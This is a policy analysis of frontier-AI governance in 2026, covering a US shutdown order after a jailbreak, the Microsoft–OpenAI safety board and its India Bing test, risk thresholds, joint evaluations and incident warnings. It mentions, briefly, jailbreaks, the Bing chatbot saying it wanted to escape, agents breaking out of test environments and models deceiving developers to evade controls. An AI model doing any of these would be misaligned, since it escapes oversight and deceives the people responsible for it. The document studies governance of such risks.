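- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools already allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

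By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two, because it exposed a few flaws that weaker models could also find. Governments could turn a shared scale into a common threshold by agreeing on a score above which a model must go offline. The draft sets no such score and instead guides how companies respond. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

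The European Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform should make it easier for developers to trust ENISA with their models, but they would still need American permission if the US Commerce Department imposed another order. For private contracts, Spencer Fane recommends clauses on notice, reduced fees and a tested replacement model, and thinks replacement requirements may become standard.

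### Whether the order made anyone safer

Supporters of the power to stop a model can argue that it works quickly. Anthropic shut down both products within hours, whereas the EU's procedure for disputed bans can leave a product on sale in some countries for months. Speed matters for a model that, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 12 June officials could not be sure that Amazon's technique would stay limited in what it could unlock. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but expected that someone eventually would. Commerce could also reverse a mistaken shutdown, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

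Later tests suggested that this particular danger was small. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Chinese military intelligence would therefore have gained little from using Fable 5 for that task. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position. According to Anthropic, CAISI also considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler cited a government evaluation, but S&P Global's report of the hearing includes no results from it.

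Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to limit the danger, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order's wording covered the foreign staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Commerce therefore shut out an experienced second testing team just when the warning needed checking.

The case for a stop depends on how long it lasts. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm from leaving the model running while experts check, and C the cost of switching it off for that time, stopping is worthwhile when

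p × H > C.

On the first evening, p was uncertain, H could have been very large, and C was small for a few hours offline. p fell as tests showed that weaker models could do the same thing, while C rose each day. These changes support a stop of a few days much better than one of 18 days. Officials could have acted just as fast with an order that expired after, say, three days unless Commerce renewed it with published reasons. Under the actual order, the models stayed off by default, so Anthropic had to negotiate while its competitors kept selling.

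### How much harm the cut-off did

The direct harm was probably modest. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products had to switch models at short notice.

Security teams had a stronger complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that executives, in their letter to the government, wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview, so delaying access to its successor plausibly left some flaws unfixed for longer. American defenders on Commerce's list waited two weeks, and foreign ones waited longer. The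 longer wait abroad weakens the safety argument, because software used in Europe and the United States often contains the same flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes a similar point, that such models can help cyber defenders everywhere.

The exposure would be much greater with a model that hospitals or electricity companies had used for a year, because the same kind of letter could withdraw it with 90 minutes' notice. Allies could not have judged in June whether the danger justified cutting off service, because Washington had not given them the evidence. They also could do nothing to meet Washington's conditions for restoring service, which concerned Anthropic's safeguards and the company's cooperation with the US government.

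## The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI for approving releases

Foreign users had no say in whether Anthropic's models stayed online in June 2026. Years earlier, Microsoft and OpenAI had tried to give both partners a say through a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Both companies are American, but the board is still a useful test of a joint veto because control was split much as it is when one country's developer uses another country's data centre. OpenAI developed the models, while Microsoft invested billions, owned the servers and built the models into products such as Bing.

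### What is known about the board

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its procedures in 2021, before any law required them. They jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes adding it to a product like Bing. Staff prepared detailed papers for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The review also looked for abilities that the developers had not yet noticed. By October 2023 several frontier models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI announced that March.

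Both companies had agreed on these common thresholds but do not appear to have published them, so outsiders can't tell whether an early version of a model would have needed a review. Microsoft also ran a separate, later review of each finished product with its filters and other safeguards in place. OpenAI had no stated role in that review.

The board's members and approval rule do not appear to be public either. Requiring both companies' consent would give each a veto, while requiring only one's would let either company approve its own releases. A majority vote would need a tie-breaker if the companies had equal numbers of members, and would otherwise leave one company outnumbered. Accounts of the Indian test assume that Microsoft needed the board's approval, which suggests that it had no right to proceed alone. It is unclear who would have settled a deadlock.

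### The Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said in a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

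Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this in the same story, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the board's procedures dated from 2021, though the companies may have reorganised the board in between.

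Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint. The denial carried some weight because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation also found that the test had bypassed the joint board, and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. The evidence that the model was GPT-4 is fairly strong, because Microsoft had no reason to contradict its own spokesman with a false admission. Kokotajlo and the New Yorker agree that the board had not approved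 the test, though they may have relied on some of the same people.

Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained about a chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, well before the wider release. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, but told Semafor in February 2023 that its Indian tests, which began in late 2020, had used "earlier models".

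The new Bing opened to a limited group of users about eleven weeks after that complaint. It soon told a New York Times columnist that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. In March, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had confirmed this preview had run on GPT-4 throughout. If Shaw was right that a predecessor of the board had approved the release, the reviewers either missed this behaviour or accepted it.

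OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly with the new Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Lokmat Times. Microsoft does not seem to have faced any penalty for the Indian test. The test reportedly became part of a dispute inside OpenAI about how candid its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been. Windows Central described a report that he had failed to share information about the test, and added that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

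### A veto without control of the servers

OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 out of Bing by refusing to hand it over. Once Microsoft had a copy, OpenAI's veto depended on Microsoft keeping its word. The Lokmat Times reported that a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. Microsoft also had the servers to run them and a search engine with users, so it needed nothing more from OpenAI to start a test.

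The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argued that if OpenAI must share its models with Microsoft, Microsoft's decisions determine whether an unsafe one reaches the public, however careful OpenAI is. Its author later doubted that Microsoft had full live access, because Bing's chatbot launched on a version of GPT-4 without the training from human feedback that OpenAI had already given its own version. But partial access may be worse for safety if it leaves the partner with an older copy that has had less safety training.

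A partner that controls the servers can still have reasons to respect a veto. Suppose that launching without approval is worth G to it, the chance of discovery is d, and discovery would cost it S. Self-interest then favours asking for approval only if

d × S > G.

In India, d was low at first because the board reportedly learned of the test only from its effects on users. S seems to have been close to zero, in which case better detection alone would have changed little. OpenAI could have threatened to withhold its next model, but it was training that model on Microsoft's machines and partly with Microsoft's money.

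If stopping the test required both companies' consent, Microsoft could keep it going by refusing. Even with a right to stop it alone, OpenAI would have needed some technical control to enforce that right, such as holding a key that the model needed to run.

In Microsoft's defence, a small test is often the safest way to find problems, and Microsoft lists gradual release among its safety measures for Bing. The direct harm in India was probably minor. But the board could have approved a small test within days and received the results. By going ahead without the board, Microsoft kept OpenAI from judging the early warnings before the chatbot reached more people. A clearer contract would state that showing a model to even a few members of the public counts as deployment.

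It is unclear whether the board still exists. The 2023 paper is the latest first-hand account of its work, and each company has since described its own oversight. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management and a committee of the company's board oversees major releases (OpenAI (2025)). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) provides for checking the company's most capable models for early signs of dangerous abilities. Either system could operate with or without a joint board.

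Even if the board survives, it may now cover less of what the two companies do. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue the most advanced AI alone or with others, and since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to sell its products through any cloud company. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Amazon has joined the board, so a promise by Microsoft to wait for approval would not bind Amazon.

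### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

The companies' second mechanism concerned money and technology rights. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI intended from the start of the partnership in 2019 to license only pre-AGI technology to Microsoft. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

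The charter's definition is too vague to settle such a dispute. Willison cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test would be easier to apply than the charter's wording, but it measures danger poorly, because a model could help someone build a weapon long before it earned that much.

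Under the agreement Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement does not specify who would choose the experts, what definition they would use, how long they could take or whether their decision could be appealed.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
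| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Exclusive until AGI; continues through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
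| Computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

A positive finding would have ended Microsoft's share of revenue and its access to research, including models that OpenAI built only for internal use. It would not have returned control over deployment to OpenAI. Microsoft could keep using released models, even ones developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

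The computing limits are unusual because they restrict what a partner may train. They apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI declares AGI. Microsoft described the limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but gave no figure. They look more like protection against a competitor than a safety rule, since they do not apply to OpenAI's own models.

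The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake would still be making the decision. It noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the deal. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also planned to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that meant when they reached that point. The criticism is partly right, because the companies had negotiated the definition of AGI and kept it secret, although independent experts can check a claim against it.

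### What the 2026 amendment left of the panel

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, the companies published near-identical announcements of an amended agreement, under which revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive (OpenAI, 2026).

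Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft concluded from this wording that the AGI clause was dead. They are right that the payments and exclusive rights no longer depend on AGI, but the announcements do not mention the panel, Microsoft's access to research methods or the computing limits. The panel may therefore still exist for the research methods alone, where a finding could end Microsoft's access before 2031, or it may have been removed from the contract. Neither company's announcements name any experts or report that a panel has met.

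### Consent in advance or an outside finding

The board and the panel were built for different kinds of disagreement. Experts can settle a disputed fact, such as whether a model can do a certain job, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable. A joint board can refuse a release that one partner considers too risky, but only if someone submits the model to it.

The rules for what happens before a decision also differ. Under the October terms, Microsoft kept its revenue share and research access until the panel verified AGI, so delay would have favoured Microsoft. A model awaiting the board's approval was not supposed to be released, so delay should have favoured whichever company objected. In India, however, delay favoured Microsoft because it had the servers.

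A finding of AGI would have been easier to enforce than the board's veto. OpenAI made the payments and held the new research, so after a positive finding it could have withheld both and left Microsoft to sue. To enforce a veto, the board had to restrain the company that was running the model. Partners who want a veto to work should therefore give the side likely to object control of something the other side needs, such as the weights or part of the computing.

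An agreement could combine the two designs. Outside testers would determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and crossing it would suspend deployment until both partners consented. The testers would need the right to examine a model on their own initiative, because the partner running it might never ask them to. They would also need protection from the partners. Microsoft and OpenAI took only six months to remove most of what depended on their expert panel, and needed nobody else's consent. Two partners could drop a safety panel just as quickly unless their agreement required a regulator to approve the change.

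## Shared risk thresholds and incident warnings from Seoul to the Paris Call

Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on capability thresholds in private because only two companies had to accept them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and most of the leading developers set out to agree on similar thresholds for frontier AI as a whole.

### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the UAE's G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to monitor how close its models came to them. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop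 or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but no government or other signatory has to approve the thresholds. A company can also rewrite a threshold that one of its models is about to cross.

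Governments made a more ambitious promise on 22 May, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU undertook to identify shared thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The two kinds of dangerous ability they named were helping non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception. The United States signed the statement, but China did not.

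### What they had delivered by late 2026

The companies delivered more than the governments. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had published frontier safety policies, according to the research organisation METR. The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general statement.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act only determines which developers must test and report. The code of practice that accompanies the Act tells developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, so even under the strictest of these regimes, companies initially set the limit themselves.

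In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched by Finland and Norway. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The signatories did not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

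More than two years after Seoul, governments were asking for an institution to handle thresholds they had hoped to propose within nine months.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. All three safety frameworks cover biological weapons. Companies revise these documents often, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion.

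| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | "High": gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Upper level | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the laboratory work without human help | Significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | None |
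| Evidence | Automated tests, backed by deeper expert studies | Tests, expert probing and trials with people, weighed together | "Early warning" tests, with an alert set to sound before the model reaches the level |
| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger safeguards, but a pause only if Anthropic has a significant lead | A response plan, and a written safety case before release |
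| Who decides | Management, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |

The lower levels look alike but differ in what a company has to show. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task with 2021 tools, 6 per cent with the AI models already on sale, and 7 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 5 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 1 compared with the models already on sale.

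A company that always compares its new models with those already on the market could release five in a row, each adding one point, without any of them looking dangerous. A fixed baseline avoids this drift, but after a few years almost every capable model exceeds it, so it no longer separates the worrying models from the rest.

No government has a veto in any of the three frameworks. Companies may consult outside experts or government testers, but their own executives decide whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

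### Claude Mythos 5 under three frameworks

A finding under one framework may settle little under another, as Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the model that the Commerce Department briefly took offline, shows. Anthropic found that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's upper level, CB-2.

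Those two findings are consistent. CB-2 concerns weapons far worse than anything in the past, so a model can give a skilled team real help without reaching that threshold.

OpenAI's upper level, Critical, instead depends on whether a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The benchmark is a new agent comparable to the most dangerous recognised ones, which include anthrax and smallpox. Such an agent need not threaten more people than COVID-19 did. Mythos 5 could therefore in principle be Critical at OpenAI and below the upper level at Anthropic, even if the two companies agreed about what the model can do. It could also be below both if it mostly helped skilled teams with known agents. Anthropic's finding is not enough to determine whether Mythos 5 would meet OpenAI's test.

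Google DeepMind would learn even less from a finding about well-resourced actors, because its threshold is about actors with low to medium resources. Google would have to run its own tests.

The consequences would also differ. A Critical finding at OpenAI can interrupt training because it requires safeguards while the model is still in development, whereas Anthropic's finding did not prevent a release. If the two companies shared a machine under a rule that a "dangerous" biological finding halts a run, they would first have to agree on whose definition to use.

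### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, the clearest promise of its kind by a leading developer. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

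Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful ones carry on and set the pace. This is a serious argument, because if a rival will release an equally dangerous model within weeks, a company that pauses prevents little harm and loses its influence over how the industry behaves. The new policy makes a weaker promise but in return commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, so that outsiders can at least see what risks it is accepting.

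Even if every company adopted the rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all its competitors. No company would have to pause when the race is close, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change and concludes that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception, so both policies are in tension with the promise not to deploy.

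Companies could instead promise to pause whenever named competitors also pause. That would address Anthropic's objection, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also need a common threshold for pausing, which they do not have.

### Why thresholds are hard to align

Test results would not settle the matter even if every company ran the same tests. A rough estimate of the yearly deaths that a model adds is

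E = n × s × d,

where n is the number of attempted attacks a year, s is the increase in each attempt's chance of success, and d is the number of deaths if one succeeds. Suppose that every evaluator agrees the model raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point. One assumes ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, which gives 1,000 expected deaths. Another assumes one attempt and 1,000 deaths, which gives 10. These are invented figures, but laboratory tests can at best inform s, and nobody has good data on the other two.

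Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, has dismissed quoted percentages for human extinction as a "gut vibe check", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He is right that nobody measured them, but a company that releases a model has implicitly judged some level of risk acceptable. Refusing to write that level down as a number makes it harder for partners to discover that they disagree.

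Gomez also objected to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar". Smaller developers and smaller countries have good reason to worry about this, because the easiest way to get a common threshold would be to copy an existing company's framework, which that company would have fitted to its own models, tests and risk tolerance.

Governments that tolerate different amounts of risk can still share a lower threshold that triggers an outside test or a warning. Seoul's ministers tied their thresholds to risks that would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Those thresholds are harder to agree on than a threshold for looking more closely.

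### Joint tests by government institutes

A common scale requires different testers to get the same result when they test the same model. In November 2024, ten governments and EU bodies launched a network of AI safety institutes to work on this. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
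|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, unsupported claims when answering from a given text, and performance in several languages | Small differences in set-up can change the scores |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 on five kinds of harmful request in ten languages | Safeguards varied between languages, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones |
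| Mid-2025 | AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Results depend on settings such as how many attempts an agent gets |

The institutes designed the three exercises mainly to improve their methods, and none was meant to decide whether a frontier model had crossed a danger threshold. The first two used openly available models that any institute could run for itself. Starting with such models was sensible because a disputed result would not block a product launch.

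A separate British-American test shows how two institutes can get conflicting results on whether a model's cyber abilities have advanced. In December 2024, the two countries' institutes published their findings on o1, an OpenAI model that they had examined before its full release. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The British institute used a partly private set of 47 challenges, and o1 solved 36 per cent of those at the "apprentice" level, compared with 46 per cent for the best comparison model.

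Neither institute need have made a mistake. They used different tasks, and the tests were small. With 40 challenges and a success rate of 45 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points, so a good part of the difference could be chance. Suppose two governments had agreed that solving at least 40 per cent of such a test triggered a duty to pause. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would escape that duty about one time in five. Quadrupling the number of challenges would halve the standard error, but good new challenges are expensive, and they lose their value once developers have trained on them.

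The institutes could reduce the problem by agreeing on a private set of tasks, a fixed number of attempts and a fixed computing budget. They would also need equal access to the model. The American order of June 2026 showed that one government can interrupt that access.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration by governments and companies. In Seoul, governments and companies had signed separate texts.

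The published versions of the Paris Call differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that the list is still changing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian text does not. This discrepancy is harmless in a voluntary declaration but could matter a good deal in a treaty.

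OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta and the US government had backed the Seoul texts, so by this measure the Paris Call has less support from the most important countries and companies.

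The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This could help with the translation problem, because outsiders could see which tests, attempts and baselines a company's finding was based on. But Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so standards can still differ between countries. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

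Developers also promise to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market. But the Call sets no level of risk at which a developer must shut a model down, and it gives no partner the right to demand a shutdown. If two signatories disagreed about a training run, whoever controlled the machine would decide whether the run continued.

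The language on warnings is weaker still. The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and to early warning systems. In the detailed passage, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and other early signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could comply with that passage without sharing any warnings or setting up a mechanism.

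Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the statement's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group CeSIA also complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. The French presidency, in a communiqué summarised by ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), presented it as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since 20 companies had already made commitments in Seoul.

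The Call could still become useful if its signatories agree on how to classify incidents, which is easier than agreeing on acceptable risk. Two governments can agree that an agent breaking out of its test environment is a serious incident even if they hold different views of the model's benefits. Britain plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would put the subject before the United States and China again.

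### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have a separate arrangement. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day.

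A duty to warn needs a channel for sending warnings, a definition of the incidents it covers, a deadline and preferably an obligation to reply. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, creates a duty to warn. A country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident causes, or may cause, radioactive material to cross a border in amounts that could matter for their safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then keep them informed.

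Even that convention leaves the first judgement to the country with the accident, which may prefer to wait. Other countries can partly check by measuring radiation at home, as Sweden did when it raised the alarm about Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. AI incidents often leave no such trace. If a Chinese AI agent entered an American company's system through a rented server in a third country, American investigators might see only an ordinary intrusion.

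Experience with US–Chinese hotlines is also discouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel could avoid this if the two countries' technical staff used it routinely for minor incidents, so that answering it during a crisis would need no political decision. The countries would not have to agree on a threshold for stopping a model or give each other a veto.

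### Canada's technology stability board

In September 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a permanent "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon raised the proposal with other G7 ministers.

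On 3 December, Canada's AI minister called a global safety board urgent but did not confirm that it would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He was speaking days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected about 125,000 documents in an online export control system.

The Financial Stability Board is an interesting model because it already uses a common threshold. Each year it publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy. A committee of bank supervisors scores large banks on five equally weighted categories, including size, complexity and links to other banks. A bank's score on each indicator is roughly its share of the total for a worldwide sample of banks. Banks above a fixed overall score must hold extra capital, and the required amount rises in steps with the score.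 Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank to the list.

An AI board could combine several tests in the same way, so that the result depends less on any one of them. But a score based on shares identifies the largest players and doesn't directly measure how dangerous they are. The board would need at least some absolute tests, because relative scores would stay the same even if every frontier model doubled its ability to attack computers.

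The Financial Stability Board has no power to close a bank. Its members seek consensus, and each carries out the recommendations under its own law. Solomon's description goes further, because testing before release implies waiting for the result. He has not explained whether a bad result would block the release, who could appeal, or what would happen if the board ran late. If the board could only make recommendations, the developer's home government would still make the final decision. An American developer would then face a block only if the US government agreed, and Trump opposes international control of AI.

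A weaker board could still be useful by maintaining common definitions and confirming that companies' test results are comparable. Canada could start that work with a few willing countries, without waiting for the United States. But the board would need access to American models, which again depends on the companies and their government.

### OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach

Developers often learn of an AI incident before the country it affects, which then depends on them to pass on what they know quickly. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia of a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Several rules require someone to report such an incident, but none of the main ones clearly requires a foreign developer to warn the affected government.

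| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the personal data | Australia's privacy regulator and people at risk of serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | The model's developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
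| EU AI Act | The developer of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Trusted bodies, including the home government, as appropriate | None |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments that signed | One another | None |

Under Australian law, the duty to act on a suspected data breach falls mainly on whoever holds the data. The agency responsible for the records must act once it has reason to suspect a breach. If it has noticed nothing, its deadline does not start until somebody tells it. Any delay by the developer in telling the agency therefore adds to the time patients wait while the agency investigates.

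California's law applies to the developer, but it covers only certain "critical safety incidents". A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Exposure of health records may meet neither condition. Even if it met one, the developer would normally report to California, which has no duty under that law to warn Australia. The EU's AI Office is also not obliged to pass a report on to Australia.

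International promises add little. Australia's prime minister signed the September call for control, which urges governments to share reports of serious incidents, but OpenAI is not a party to it. OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but Australia is not on either published list of signatories. The San Francisco Declaration, which Australia and the United States both signed in November, imposes no duty to warn. The Seoul commitments direct a company towards its home government, which for OpenAI is the US government.

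A better rule would require a developer to warn the affected government directly within a day or two of having good reason to suspect its model was involved, and to send a fuller report later. Companies would object that early warnings are often wrong and could expose them to lawsuits. Agreements could address the concern about lawsuits by barring the use of a prompt warning as an admission of fault.

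The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because checking a warning costs little. Suppose a timely response would prevent A$100 million of harm. If checking a warning costs A$100,000, sending one is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the response is to shut down a service at a cost of A$10 million, the chance has to exceed 10 per cent. Partners should therefore set the threshold for a warning far below the one for a shutdown, though not so low that officials stop reading the warnings.

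## How International Space Station partners handle safety disagreements

Most agreements on AI computing are too new to show how partners behave when a safety dispute lasts for years. The International Space Station has a much longer record. Crews have lived there since 2000, and five partners supplied its parts separately but have to operate them together. The partners are the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European governments that counts as one.

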